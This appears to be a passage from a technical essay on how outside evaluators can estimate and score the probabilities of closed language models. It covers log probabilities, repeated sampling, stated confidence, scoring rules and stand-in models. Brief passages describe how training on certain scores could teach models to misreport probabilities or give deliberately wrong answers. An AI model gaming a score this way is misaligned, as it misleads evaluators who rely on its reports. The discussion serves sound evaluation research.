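The evidence on whether xAI's models return log probabilities comes from documentation for third-party software. Pydantic documents a setting for returning log probabilities for 0 to 20 tokens at each position. A library on Docs.rs marks the frequency penalty as unsupported by reasoning models but doesn't mark log probabilities that way. This suggests that xAI's reasoning models may return them, but a test is needed to confirm it.

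DeepSeek offers the most information about token probabilities. Its *Chat Completions API* describes lists of up to 20 tokens at each position, with separate lists for the reasoning.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a reason in these documents. One plausible reason is to make their models harder to copy, since a rival can learn more from a list of probabilities than from a single word. A reasoning model's probabilities are also easier to misread, because they depend on reasoning that the user may not see.

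### What a list of twenty tokens permits

Suppose the correct answer is a single token, the twenty listed tokens have a total probability of 0.98, and the last of them has 0.001. If the correct token is on the list, its log loss is exact. If it isn't, its probability is at most 0.001, so the log loss is at least 6.91, and it could be 10 or 30.

The bounds on the Brier score are much narrower. The unlisted tokens share a total probability of 0.02, and none has more than 0.001, so their squares add up to at most 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002. If the correct token is unlisted, the term 2P(y) lies between 0 and 0.002. The evaluator therefore knows the Brier score to within about 0.002 when the correct token is unlisted, and to within 0.00002 when it is listed.

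Even so, the lists are sometimes enough to tell which of two models has the lower log loss. Suppose model A lists the correct token for all 1,000 questions in a test, with a mean loss of 0.50. Model B lists it for 990, with a total loss of 480 on those. On each of the other 10, B's last listed token has a probability of 0.001, so the correct token has at most that probability and a loss of at least 6.91. B's total is then at least 480 + 10 × 6.91, which gives a mean of at least 0.549, so A is certainly better. If B's total on the 990 were 400, its mean would be at least 0.469, and the lists would not be enough to tell which model is better.

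Filling each gap with the largest possible value, 0.001 in this case, favours the models with the worst misses, as the add-one correction does. A model that gave the truth one chance in a billion is treated as if it had given it one in a thousand. DeepSeek's convention can have the opposite effect. Its API reports the log probability of any token outside the top 20 as −9999.0, which is a marker and not an estimate. If the marker is averaged with the real values, a single such token in 10,000 raises the mean log loss by 1.0 and multiplies the perplexity by 2.7.

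In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) assign the missing probability to a single extra token called "other", then compute the entropy of the model's next token. Merging many possible tokens into one makes the result slightly too low. It would also make the sum of squares in a Brier score too high, by at most 0.02² = 0.0004 in the example above.

These APIs also return log probabilities only for the text that the model generated. If the correct answer takes three tokens and the model began with a different word, the list at the first position may include the probability of the correct first token, but the evaluator also needs the second token's probability given the first, and the third's given both. DeepSeek has a beta feature that makes the model begin its reply with user-supplied text. If it works together with log probabilities, an evaluator could supply the correct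 answer one token at a time and read each token's probability. If these were 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the answer's probability would be their product, 0.36, and the log loss would be 1.02. This method requires a request for every token and fails if any token is missing from the list.

### One answer, many wordings

A model can usually write the same answer in more than one way. If the answer is seven, it may write "7", "seven", "Seven", "It's 7" or "The answer is seven". Even a single string can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way, such as "14" as one token or as "1" followed by "4". The probability of the answer is the sum of the probabilities of all these token sequences, whereas each log probability is for one token in one position.

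Suppose the first-token list shows "7" at 0.40, "seven" at 0.20 and "The" at 0.30, with 0.10 spread over other tokens. An evaluator who looks up only "7" records a log loss of 0.92. Adding "seven" lowers it to 0.51, assuming the reply stops after either token. The replies that begin with "The" or another token might all give the answer seven, or none might, so the true probability is between 0.60 and 1.

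Scoring the probability of one token, rather than the total probability of all wordings of the answer, can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the correct answer is 7. If one model gives "7" a probability of 0.50 and nothing to other wordings, and another gives 0.40 to "7" and 0.30 to "seven", the first scores better on the token, but the second scores better on the answer because its total is 0.70.

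Toney-Wails and Wails ran into both problems when they asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to produce random outcomes, such as a card or a roulette spin. GPT-4.1 gave roulette results as a number and a colour ("27 Black"), while DeepSeek-Chat gave only the number. They added "Respond only with the result" to every prompt, because any introductory words would change the probabilities of what follows. They also note that the providers return log probabilities only for the sequence the model generated, so nobody can add up the probabilities of all the possible sequences for an answer of several tokens.

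A fixed answer format, such as a single letter or digit, removes most of the difficulty. But it changes the task slightly, and the evaluator still has to check that the model follows it. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, warn that the first token may begin a preliminary comment instead of the answer.

### Averages over reasoning paths

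For a reasoning model, the probability of an answer is an average over everything that the model might have written before it. Write x for the prompt, r for a particular reasoning path and a for the answer:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(a | x, r), summed over all paths r

There are far too many possible paths to compute this sum. A log probability the API returns after one path is log P(a | x, r), which applies only to that path.

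Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning paths lead to answer A and 30% lead to answer B, and the model ends each path by giving its conclusion a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. But an evaluator who runs the model once and reads the token probability of A will see either 0.99 or 0.01. If the reasoning text has already stated a conclusion, the final token will often just repeat it, so we should expect probabilities close to 0 or 1.

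As with the parameter draws of a Bayesian model, the evaluator should average the probabilities over many reasoning paths before taking the logarithm. Averaging the log losses of single paths overstates the loss, and more runs do not fix this. When A is correct, the log loss from a single path is 0.01 in 70% of runs and 4.61 in the rest, for an average of 1.39. The log loss of the true probability, 0.696, is 0.36. The gap arises in the same way as the slack in the variational bound, with the reasoning path as the hidden variable.

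The Brier score has the same problem and an exact solution. Single-path Brier scores average 0.41 in this example, although the Brier score of the true distribution is 0.82. They go wrong because the sum of squares multiplies each path's probabilities by themselves. With two independent paths that give probabilities P₁ and P₂, the estimate

P₁(y) + P₂(y) − Σ P₁(x) P₂(x)

is unbiased. It is the two-draw Brier estimate with each draw replaced by the probabilities it came from, so it is also less noisy. Evaluators could use it with DeepSeek's models, as long as each answer is a single token and they allow for the small unlisted remainder.

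The single-path score is sometimes correct. If a product runs the model once and shows users the token probabilities as a forecast, then 1.39 is the correct average loss for that forecast, although the product would do better to combine several runs. But an evaluator who wants to know how often the model gives each answer needs the average over paths.

### Repeated sampling

The usual remedy for both problems is to ask the same question many times in separate conversations. Each run samples its own reasoning and wording. The evaluator then groups the replies by meaning, and the share of replies that give a particular answer is an unbiased estimate of that answer's probability. This works with any API, even one that returns only text.

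The share of samples that give an answer is a noisy estimate of the model's probability of giving it. If that probability is 70%, the share has a standard error of 0.11 with 16 samples and 0.05 with 100. If the model's true probabilities of a "yes" are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across many questions, the correlation between the true probability and the observed share of "yes" answers rises with the number of samples, m, as √(m/(m + 2)).

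| Samples per question | Correlation with the true probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

Sixteen samples are enough to tell a likely answer from an unlikely one, but far too few to estimate the log loss when the model rarely gives the correct answer, because that answer may well not appear at all. Two samples per question are enough for an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. To estimate the log score, the evaluator can keep sampling until the correct answer appears (inverse binomial sampling).

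Grouping the replies adds its own errors, which matter most for rare answers. Suppose the person or program that reads the replies misses 1% of those that give a certain answer and wrongly counts 1% of the rest. An answer that the model gives once in a thousand replies would then seem to occur about 11 times in a thousand, and about 10 of those would be mistakes. Someone measuring a rare failure therefore has to check every apparent case by hand, and ideally some of the other replies too.

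Cost is the other obstacle. A test of 1,000 questions with 16 samples each takes 16,000 runs, or 80 million tokens if the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning per run. Anthropic's compatible interface returns only one reply per request. It also lacks prompt caching, which makes repeated prompts cheaper and is available through Anthropic's own software. The model may also change partway through a long test. DeepSeek returns a "fingerprint" of the system's configuration with each reply, so an evaluator can at least look for a change.

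Where log probabilities are available, they can replace many repeated requests. Thelwall and Yang asked GPT-4o-mini to grade 96,800 journal articles on the four-point scale of the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national review of university research. Earlier studies had asked the model to grade each article up to 30 times and averaged the grades, which would take up to 2.9 million requests for this collection. Thelwall and Yang instead read the probabilities of the alternative grades from the reply and computed a weighted average. If the model writes "3" but assigns a probability of 0.7 to "3" and 0.3 to "4", the grade is 3.3.

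The token probabilities matched the spread of grades across repeated requests reasonably well. The weighted averages also correlated slightly better than the plain grades with the quality of the authors' departments. The comparison used department averages because the grades that experts gave to individual articles no longer exist. This is close to the best case for token probabilities, since the model did no separate reasoning and the answer was a single digit.

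### Temperature and truncated sampling

Sampling recovers the distribution that the API draws from, which may differ from the one the model computed. Providers and users commonly adjust the model's distribution in two ways. Setting the *temperature* to T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so temperatures below 1 make likely tokens more likely. *Nucleus sampling*, usually set with the parameter top_p, draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen total probability.

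The table shows the effect on three single-token answers that the model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Setting | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Log loss if the third is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 3.83 |
| Temperature 1, top_p 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | Infinite |
| Temperature 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

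At temperature 0, repeated sampling gives the same answer every time, except when small computational differences between runs change it, so it provides no information about the model's uncertainty. With top_p at 0.8, sampling never produces the third answer.

Because temperature acts on tokens, it can change which answer is most common. Suppose a model has five ways to express answer A, each with a probability of 0.12, and one way to express answer B, with a probability of 0.40. At temperature 1 it answers A 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it answers B 69% of the time, and at temperature 0 it always answers B. An evaluator who knows only how often each answer came up at temperature 0.5 cannot recover the original 60%.

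Small amounts of truncation add up over a long reasoning path. If truncation removes 2% of the probability at each of 1,000 steps, an untruncated model would choose only tokens that truncation allows about twice in a billion runs. The final answers may still be similar, since most of the removed tokens would be odd word choices. But a rare failure that begins with an unlikely step may never appear in the sample.

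Evaluators often can't choose these settings. OpenAI doesn't accept temperature or top_p while reasoning is on. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists both as ignored for that model, although Anthropic's compatibility table still describes them as supported. On DeepSeek's API, temperature has no effect in thinking mode. For deepseek-v4-pro, one of DeepSeek's two models, top_p in that mode is fixed at 0.95 if the request allows tool calls and at 1.0 otherwise, so giving the model a calculator also changes the sampling.

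For most purposes, the right settings are those users will get, and the score then applies to the model with those settings. An evaluator looking for rare failures has a reason to prefer temperature 1 without truncation where the API permits it, because a lower temperature or truncation can hide those failures.

Log probabilities may also fail to match the samples. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat each to roll a die five times, and then five more times with the word "fair" in the prompt. Both models answered "4" in all ten trials. GPT-4.1's average probabilities for its answers were 0.96 and 0.92 on the two prompts, which is consistent with those results. DeepSeek-Chat's averages were 0.3 and 0.59, and ten independent draws at those probabilities would all be fours less than one time in two thousand. The API may have sampled from a narrower distribution than the one it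 reported, or the averages may include something other than the digit itself. An evaluator can run this check with a few queries, and should do so before replacing samples with log probabilities.

### The probability of saying something

The same experiment shows that the probability a model assigns to an answer need not be an estimate of anything. When asked to flip a fair coin, both models answered heads every time, with token probabilities above 0.99. An evaluator who treats a probability of 0.999 for heads as a forecast of a real fair coin would calculate an expected log loss of 3.45, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of one half. Yet a model that always answers heads may well give even odds if asked for a percentage.

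Toney-Wails and Wails judge the models by whether their answers follow the true odds. Both models failed in all ten scenarios, although every answer was a possible outcome. Telling them to choose fairly or uniformly at random helped only a little, and sometimes made the results worse. For example, DeepSeek-Chat's average probability for the card it named rose from 0.6 to 0.994, when the correct value is 1/52, or 0.019. Toney-Wails and Wails also cite Lovering and colleagues, who described draws from a bag with known numbers of red and blue marbles. The token probabilities for the two colours did not match the proportions in the bag and shifted with the wording of the prompt.

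These results matter if someone uses the model to simulate, for example, the answers of a survey population. They are weaker evidence about its value as a forecaster. If the question has one fixed answer, variation between the model's answers is a more reasonable sign of uncertainty, though a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

Some auditing tools present token probabilities directly as a measure of confidence. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for compliance officers and other non-programmers, which displays the probability of each generated token. The paper suggests summarising a whole reply by its mean log probability per token, and treats low values as a warning that the model may have made something up. The coin flips show that a high value can accompany an answer that deserves no confidence. A low value can also be harmless, because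 a model that is sure of a fact but has ten equally good ways to phrase it will give each phrasing a low probability.

### Multiple-choice tests

A model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test can depend on the scoring method, even though having only a few possible answers seems to avoid most of these problems. Evaluators use at least two methods. In *likelihood scoring*, they compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and count the question as correct if the right option has the highest probability. In *generated scoring*, they let the model write a reply and extract its choice. The two methods can also rank two models differently.

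One reason is that a sampled answer may not be the most probable one. For example, a test might have two options for every question.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct option | 0.6 on every question | 0.95 on 90% of questions, 0.05 on the rest |
| Accuracy by likelihood | 100% | 90% |
| Expected accuracy of one sampled answer at temperature 1 | 60% | 86% |
| Mean log loss | 0.51 | 0.35 |

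Model A is more accurate than model B when scored by likelihood, but much less accurate when scored on generated answers. Taking the majority of 15 sampled answers raises A's accuracy to 79%, still below B's, which stays at about 90%. Sampling at temperature 0 would bring A's accuracy on generated answers back to 100% and B's to 90%, provided that the models reply with only the option's letter.

When a model's reply doesn't begin with an answer letter, likelihood scoring and scoring the generated reply can disagree even at temperature 0. Suppose the first-token probabilities are 0.90 for "The", 0.05 for "B" and 0.03 for "C". Likelihood scoring records B as the model's choice. But after writing "The correct answer is", the model might give C a probability of 0.8. The letter probabilities at the first position are then a poor guide to the reply that a user would see. Models differ in how often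 they begin with a comment, so this error can lower one model's score far more than another's.

Some evaluators compare the probabilities of each option's full text instead of its letter, which makes the result depend on the options' lengths. A one-token option with probability 0.15 beats a four-token option whose tokens have probabilities 0.15, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, because the product of those four is 0.11. If the evaluator corrects for length by taking the geometric mean per token, the longer option wins by 0.58 to 0.15. Neither rule is clearly right, since the first penalizes long options and the second favors options whose later words are easy to guess from the earlier ones.

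The two approaches differed only slightly on Thelwall and Yang's grading task, which is close to a four-option test. Their model replied in a predictable format and did no separate reasoning. With a reasoning model, likelihood scoring would either skip the reasoning, and so test a weaker system, or follow a single reasoning path, so that the probabilities reflect that path's conclusion.

The choice of scoring method also affects comparisons between open and closed models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the likelihood of every option exactly, but GPT-6 Astra returns only its written answer. An evaluator who scores the open model by likelihood and GPT-6 Astra by its written answers cannot tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the method. Scoring written answers works for both models, with the same prompt, answer-extraction rule and number of samples per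 question.

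## Asking a model for its probability, or using a stand-in model

Repeated sampling works with an interface that returns only text, but it can take thousands of requests. An evaluator who can't make that many can instead ask the model to state a probability and grade that number, or read the probability from a different model whose internals are visible. Neither number is the probability that the closed model gives to its answers. In the scores below, lower is better unless the text says otherwise, and the Brier score is the squared error.

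### Grading a report

A proper scoring rule can grade a probability that a model states just as it grades a human forecaster's. But the stated probability need not match how often the model gives the corresponding answer. A model that correctly gives rain a 30% chance may sensibly say no every time it is asked whether it will rain. Its stated 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while a forecast of 0%, taken from how often it says yes, scores 0.30 and has an infinite expected log loss.

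Models struggle to match their answers to a probability even when told to. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to choose between two answers with a given probability. For every model it tested, the frequency of the answers followed a step function, jumping from one extreme to the other instead of rising with the requested probability.

A stated probability is suitable for judging a model's forecasts, but not for estimating how often the model will do something. A model's statement that it would reveal a password in 1% of conversations is a forecast of its own behaviour, and may be wrong like any other forecast.

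Stated probabilities also tend to fall on a few values. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, who found that most were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 5 does little harm, since it moves the report by at most 0.025 and adds at most 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. The larger loss comes from using the same number for very different cases. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Nearly all the probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it had the worst Brier score of the 15, at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6, whose probabilities covered the whole range, tied for the best at 0.103.

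In some tasks, a model's stated probability adds almost nothing to its answer. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes agents that analysed simulated market data, submitted a forecasting model and stated the probability that it would beat a simple benchmark. The commercial agents reported a positive conclusion exactly when that probability was at least 50%. When Opus reached a positive conclusion, its stated probability averaged 59%, but its forecasting model beat the benchmark 41% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 54% and 8%. Adding the stated probability to a prediction based on the yes-or-no conclusion alone improved the Brier score by at most 0.005.

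The wording of the request can matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tried four versions of the prompt on Prophet Arena, their benchmark of live questions from a prediction market. Each model's Brier score changed by 0.01 or less, and GPT-5 ranked first with every version. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that small open models were more sensitive. When the models rated trivia answers, their stated confidence was 0.11 higher on average for the dataset's standard form of an answer than for another correct form. Their confidence in a correct answer was only 0.06 higher than in a plausible wrong one.

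With little extra computation, an evaluator can check a model's stated probability by asking for the probability of "yes" and, separately, the probability of "no". If the answers are 70% and 40%, the evaluator can average 70% and 60% (100% − 40%) and use 65%. Yang and colleagues found that this reduced calibration error for four of five models.

### Zeros and the clip level

If a model states 0% for something that then happens, its average log loss is infinite. Evaluators usually prevent this by clipping, which means raising any probability below a small floor to that floor. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a floor of 0.001 when comparing models with market prices on a logarithmic scale, which caps the loss on any question at 6.9. Its prompt also tells models not to state 0 or 1 unless the outcome is impossible or certain.

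The floor can determine which model scores better, for example when model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on 990 questions and 0 on the other 10, while model B gives it 0.90 on all 1,000.

| Floor | Mean log loss of A | Mean log loss of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.097 | 0.105 | A |
| 0.001 | 0.120 | 0.105 | B |
| 0.000001 | 0.189 | 0.105 | B |

The ranking changes at a floor of about 0.004. No particular floor can be justified, because the text does not show whether A's zeros mean 0.4% or one in a million. The Brier score needs no floor, and B does slightly better on it, with 0.0100 against A's 0.0125.

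Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlphaBet* that a floor also makes the log score improper. With a floor of 0.001, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 0.2% chance expects a lower loss from stating zero. The loss is capped at 6.9 if the event happens and is zero if it does not. On a yes-or-no question, stating zero gives a lower expected loss than stating the true belief for any belief below about 0.27%. The evaluator can avoid this by clipping at both ends, so that 0 becomes 0.001 and 1 becomes 0.999. The score is then proper again, although it cannot distinguish between beliefs beyond the limits.

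Evaluators also need a rule for answers that contain no usable probability. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues score these answers as if the model had given every option equal probability. When the models used research tools without memory, gpt-oss-120b failed to give a usable forecast 19% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. With four options, an equal split has a Brier score of 0.75 on the scale they use, while a confident wrong forecast scores close to 2, so a model that gives no usable forecast on the hardest questions is penalised less than one that is confidently wrong. Leaving out the failures would be worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score refusals as a random guess at 25% confidence because excluding them would favour models that refuse hard questions.

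### Stated, sampled and token-based probabilities compared

Yang and colleagues compared stated probabilities with sampled ones on 100 events. To get a sampled probability, they asked each model for a yes or no ten times and used the share of yeses. In a third version, they weighted each answer by the confidence the model gave with it. Each cell in the table shows the Brier score followed by the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate the ECE, the evaluator groups forecasts with similar probabilities, measures the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps.

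| Model | Stated | Ten answers | Ten answers, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.165 / 0.020 | 0.239 / 0.071 | 0.181 / 0.046 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 / 0.036 | 0.231 / 0.110 | 0.201 / 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 / 0.046 | 0.241 / 0.071 | 0.189 / 0.050 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 / 0.117 | 0.238 / 0.115 | 0.205 / 0.091 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 / 0.153 | 0.267 / 0.129 | 0.214 / 0.125 |

Stated probabilities had the best Brier score for all five models and the best calibration for three. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result for sampling to its coarseness, since ten answers can only give multiples of 10%. But the noise from ten draws adds at most 0.025 to the expected Brier score, and the gaps are between 0.052 and 0.074. The rest is probably due to the step function. A model that thinks an event has a 30% chance answers no nearly every time, so more samples would not fix this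 part of the gap.

Stated distributions also did well in research that tries to reproduce how a population would answer a public opinion survey. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses them because Meister and colleagues found them more accurate than token probabilities or a string of sampled answers. Token probabilities put too much weight on a few answers.

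The results are less favourable when small open models rate their own answers to factual questions. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of stated confidence on five question-answering datasets. The average ECE was 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.44 for Ministral-8B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, Ministral-8B's ECE was 0.68.

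Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probabilities for the same answers. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, which gave 20 combinations. Besides the ECE, they report the *AUROC*, the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Higher is better, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Confidence measure | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
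|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token measures have almost the same calibration error, but they err in opposite directions. The average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question, which was mostly too low, and 0.73 after the original prompt, which was too high in every combination. On each metric, changing the prompt reversed whether stated or token confidence was better in 8 of the 20 combinations. Earlier studies disagreed about which is better, perhaps partly because their prompts differed. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

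Two other comparisons favour token probabilities. Thelwall and Yang, whose journal grades improved slightly with token probabilities, also asked GPT-4o-mini for the percentage chance of each grade. The resulting scores matched departmental quality substantially less well than the model's plain grades did. Pauk and Pacheco (2025), in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, used confidence scores to label the moral themes of political tweets and the roles of the people and things mentioned. For themes, the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels (higher is better), was 0.50 with the probability of the token "true", 0.42 with stated confidence and 0.39 with repeated sampling. For roles, the figures were 0.44, 0.26 and 0.39.

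For forecasts of uncertain events by large models, asking directly for a probability has worked better than repeatedly asking for a yes-or-no answer. For facts and classifications, token probabilities are often better if the interface provides them and the evaluator reads them under the prompt that produced the answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites work by Wang and colleagues in which models were asked for a full distribution over candidate answers instead of one answer and its confidence. This improved the Brier score and ECE on several datasets, but it worsened both for Qwen3-4B on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems.

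### How forecasting benchmarks use stated probabilities

Prophet Arena divides each event into yes-or-no propositions, such as one for each team that could win a championship. The model states a probability p for each, and the score is the average of (p − o)² over the propositions, where o is 1 if the proposition came true and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues then average over events. Across 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sport, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.184 and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.219. Always stating 50% would score 0.25.

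The market prices scored 0.187, and every model saw them before answering. A model that copied them would have come close to the top, and the margin of error on GPT-5's score is 0.006, so the ranking is weak evidence of which leading model has insight of its own. In *Forecast-Dojo*, by contrast, the prompt did not include the market's probabilities, and all twelve models did worse than the market. The best model scored 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market.

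The two benchmarks' scores are on different scales. *Forecast-Dojo* adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, while Prophet Arena averages them over propositions, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 on the first and 0.25 on the second. Averaging also makes events with many options look easy. If thirty teams could win, a forecast of zero for every team scores 1/30, or about 0.033.

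An average score can obscure skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about events that occur 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses improves the overall Brier score only from 0.149 to 0.125. The paper recommends reporting the Brier score, calibration and the log score together.

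A score also favours models trained on it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of one model on different scoring rules and tested them on 965 questions. The version trained on the log score had the best log score and ECE, and the version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score.

Even training on a proper score can teach a model to misreport. A popular method, GRPO, has the model make several forecasts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version divides each forecast's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues show that, in large groups, this gives less weight to outcomes under which the scores vary more. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance of yes, and the scores vary three times as much when the answer is no.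 Training then pulls the report towards 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3/3), or 87.5%. When Ye and colleagues left out the division, Brier scores improved and accuracy was largely unchanged.

### One answer and one probability

Some questions have no fixed list of options, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, ask the model for its best answer and the probability q that this answer is right. Another language model decides whether the answer matches the truth. The score, with higher values better, is

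- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if the answer is wrong.

This is the Brier score 2P(y) − Σ P(x)², assuming every other answer has probability zero. If the chosen answer has probability c of being right and the model states probability q, the expected score is 2cq − q². This is highest at q = c, where it equals c², so the model scores best by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's probability honestly.

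Using plain squared error for the model's own answer is riskier. ffrench-Constant and colleagues do this in their multiple-choice test, and so does *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting agents. If a model honestly reports a probability c that its answer is right, its expected squared error is c(1 − c), which is small both when the answer is almost certainly right and when it is almost certainly wrong.

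| Behaviour | Squared error (lower is better) | Chandak and colleagues' score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Right half the time, states 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Guesses among four options, states 25% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Gives an answer it knows is wrong, states 0% | 0 | 0 |

Squared error ranks the more knowledgeable model last. Five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested scored worse than a random guesser's 0.1875, but that alone does not show that a guesser's probabilities would be more useful. There is no evidence that models deliberately give wrong answers to lower their error, though training on this score could teach them to.

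Chandak and colleagues' version avoids that problem, but its score doesn't depend on how the model would divide the remaining probability. Suppose two models both name the wrong candidate with 50% confidence. One would give the actual winner 45% and the other would give her 1%, and both would spread the rest thinly over many other names. Both get −0.25, but if they had stated full distributions, their Brier scores would have been about 0.45 and −0.23.

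The missing probabilities affect the log score even more, because it needs the probability of the true answer, which the model doesn't state when it names a wrong one. *WorldReasoner* then uses one minus the stated confidence, which assumes that all the remaining probability was on the true answer. A model that is 60% confident in a wrong answer therefore gets a log loss of 0.92, even if it gave the true answer only 1% and its actual log loss was 4.61.

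The matching step also adds errors. Chandak and colleagues found that their grading models were right in at least 95% of cases. If the grader rejects a correct answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.95, the score falls from almost 1 to −0.90.

### Reading the probability from another model

The second substitute is a stand-in, usually a small open model. In the simplest version, the evaluator feeds the question and the closed model's answer into the stand-in and reads the probability it gives each token. The closed model has to answer only once, or not at all if the evaluator just wants the probability of the true outcome.

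Without further training, a stand-in's probabilities reflect the stand-in rather than the model that wrote the answer. The stand-in may give a correct but obscure fact a low probability simply because it hasn't learned the fact. Style also affects the probabilities. In Kim and Kang's experiment, a model gave an answer it had written under the current prompt a token probability 0.19 higher than one it had written under a different prompt. We should expect text from a different model to distort the probabilities at least as much.

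Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, train the stand-in to imitate the closed model:

1. Send the closed model many prompts, several times each, and keep the responses to each prompt that agree most with one another.
2. Train the small model to predict those responses token by token.
3. At the same time, train a second network to tell the two models' responses apart, and train the small model to fool it.
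4. Feed a new answer from the closed model into the small one, and turn the raw scores it computes for the likeliest tokens into a measure of reliability.

The tests used biomedical questions, general trivia and questions designed to trigger common misconceptions. The method's AUROC was on average 18.2% higher than that of the best competing method that also had no access to the closed model's internals. A stand-in 1% the size of the closed model was enough. The method can therefore help flag doubtful answers. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and the reliability measure is not a probability, so an evaluator has to calibrate it before using it in a scoring rule.

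Cui and colleagues argue for small stand-ins partly because small models' confidence tends to reflect the gaps in their knowledge more accurately. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found the opposite pattern in stated probabilities. Within each generation of a model family, the larger model had the better Brier score.

For a log score, the evaluator could use the small model's token probabilities directly. Write Q for the true distribution of outcomes, P for the closed model's distribution and R for the stand-in's. The expected log loss computed from the stand-in is

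−Σ Q(y) log R(y) = −Σ Q(y) log P(y) + Σ Q(y) log [P(y)/R(y)]

The first term on the right is the closed model's loss, which the evaluator wants to measure. The second term arises because the stand-in imitates the closed model imperfectly, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the closed model gives it 90%.

| Source of the probability | Probability of the event | Expected log loss |
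|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 0.90 | 0.765 |
| Cautious stand-in | 0.80 | 0.639 |
| Overconfident stand-in | 0.97 | 1.073 |

The cautious stand-in makes the closed model look better than it is, because the stand-in's imitation error partly cancels the closed model's overconfidence, while the overconfident stand-in makes the closed model look worse. An evaluator who has only the stand-in's loss cannot tell how much of it comes from the closed model and how much from the stand-in.

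The stand-in is also likely to be least accurate at low probabilities, where the log score is most sensitive. The score depends on the probability given to the outcome that actually happens, which may be one the closed model rarely writes. If the closed model gives that outcome a probability of 0.001, a few responses per prompt will almost never include it, and the stand-in's estimate has to come from other prompts. An estimate of 0.02 would make the loss on that question 3.0 lower than the closed model's. Keeping only the responses that agree with one another makes this worse, because it removes rare answers from the training data.

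For short answers, the evaluator can measure how well the imitation works. Draw two independent answers x₁ and x₂ from the closed model and compute

I(x₁ = x₂) − R(x₁) − R(x₂) + Σ R(x)²

where I(x₁ = x₂) is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. This is an unbiased estimate of Σ (P(x) − R(x))², the squared distance between the two models' distributions. But the same two draws also give an unbiased estimate of the closed model's own Brier score, without a stand-in. A stand-in is more useful when the evaluator has too many questions to sample each one twice, and can run this check on a random subset. Even then, a small squared distance does not rule out large errors in the log score for improbable answers.

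## What outside evaluators can and cannot establish

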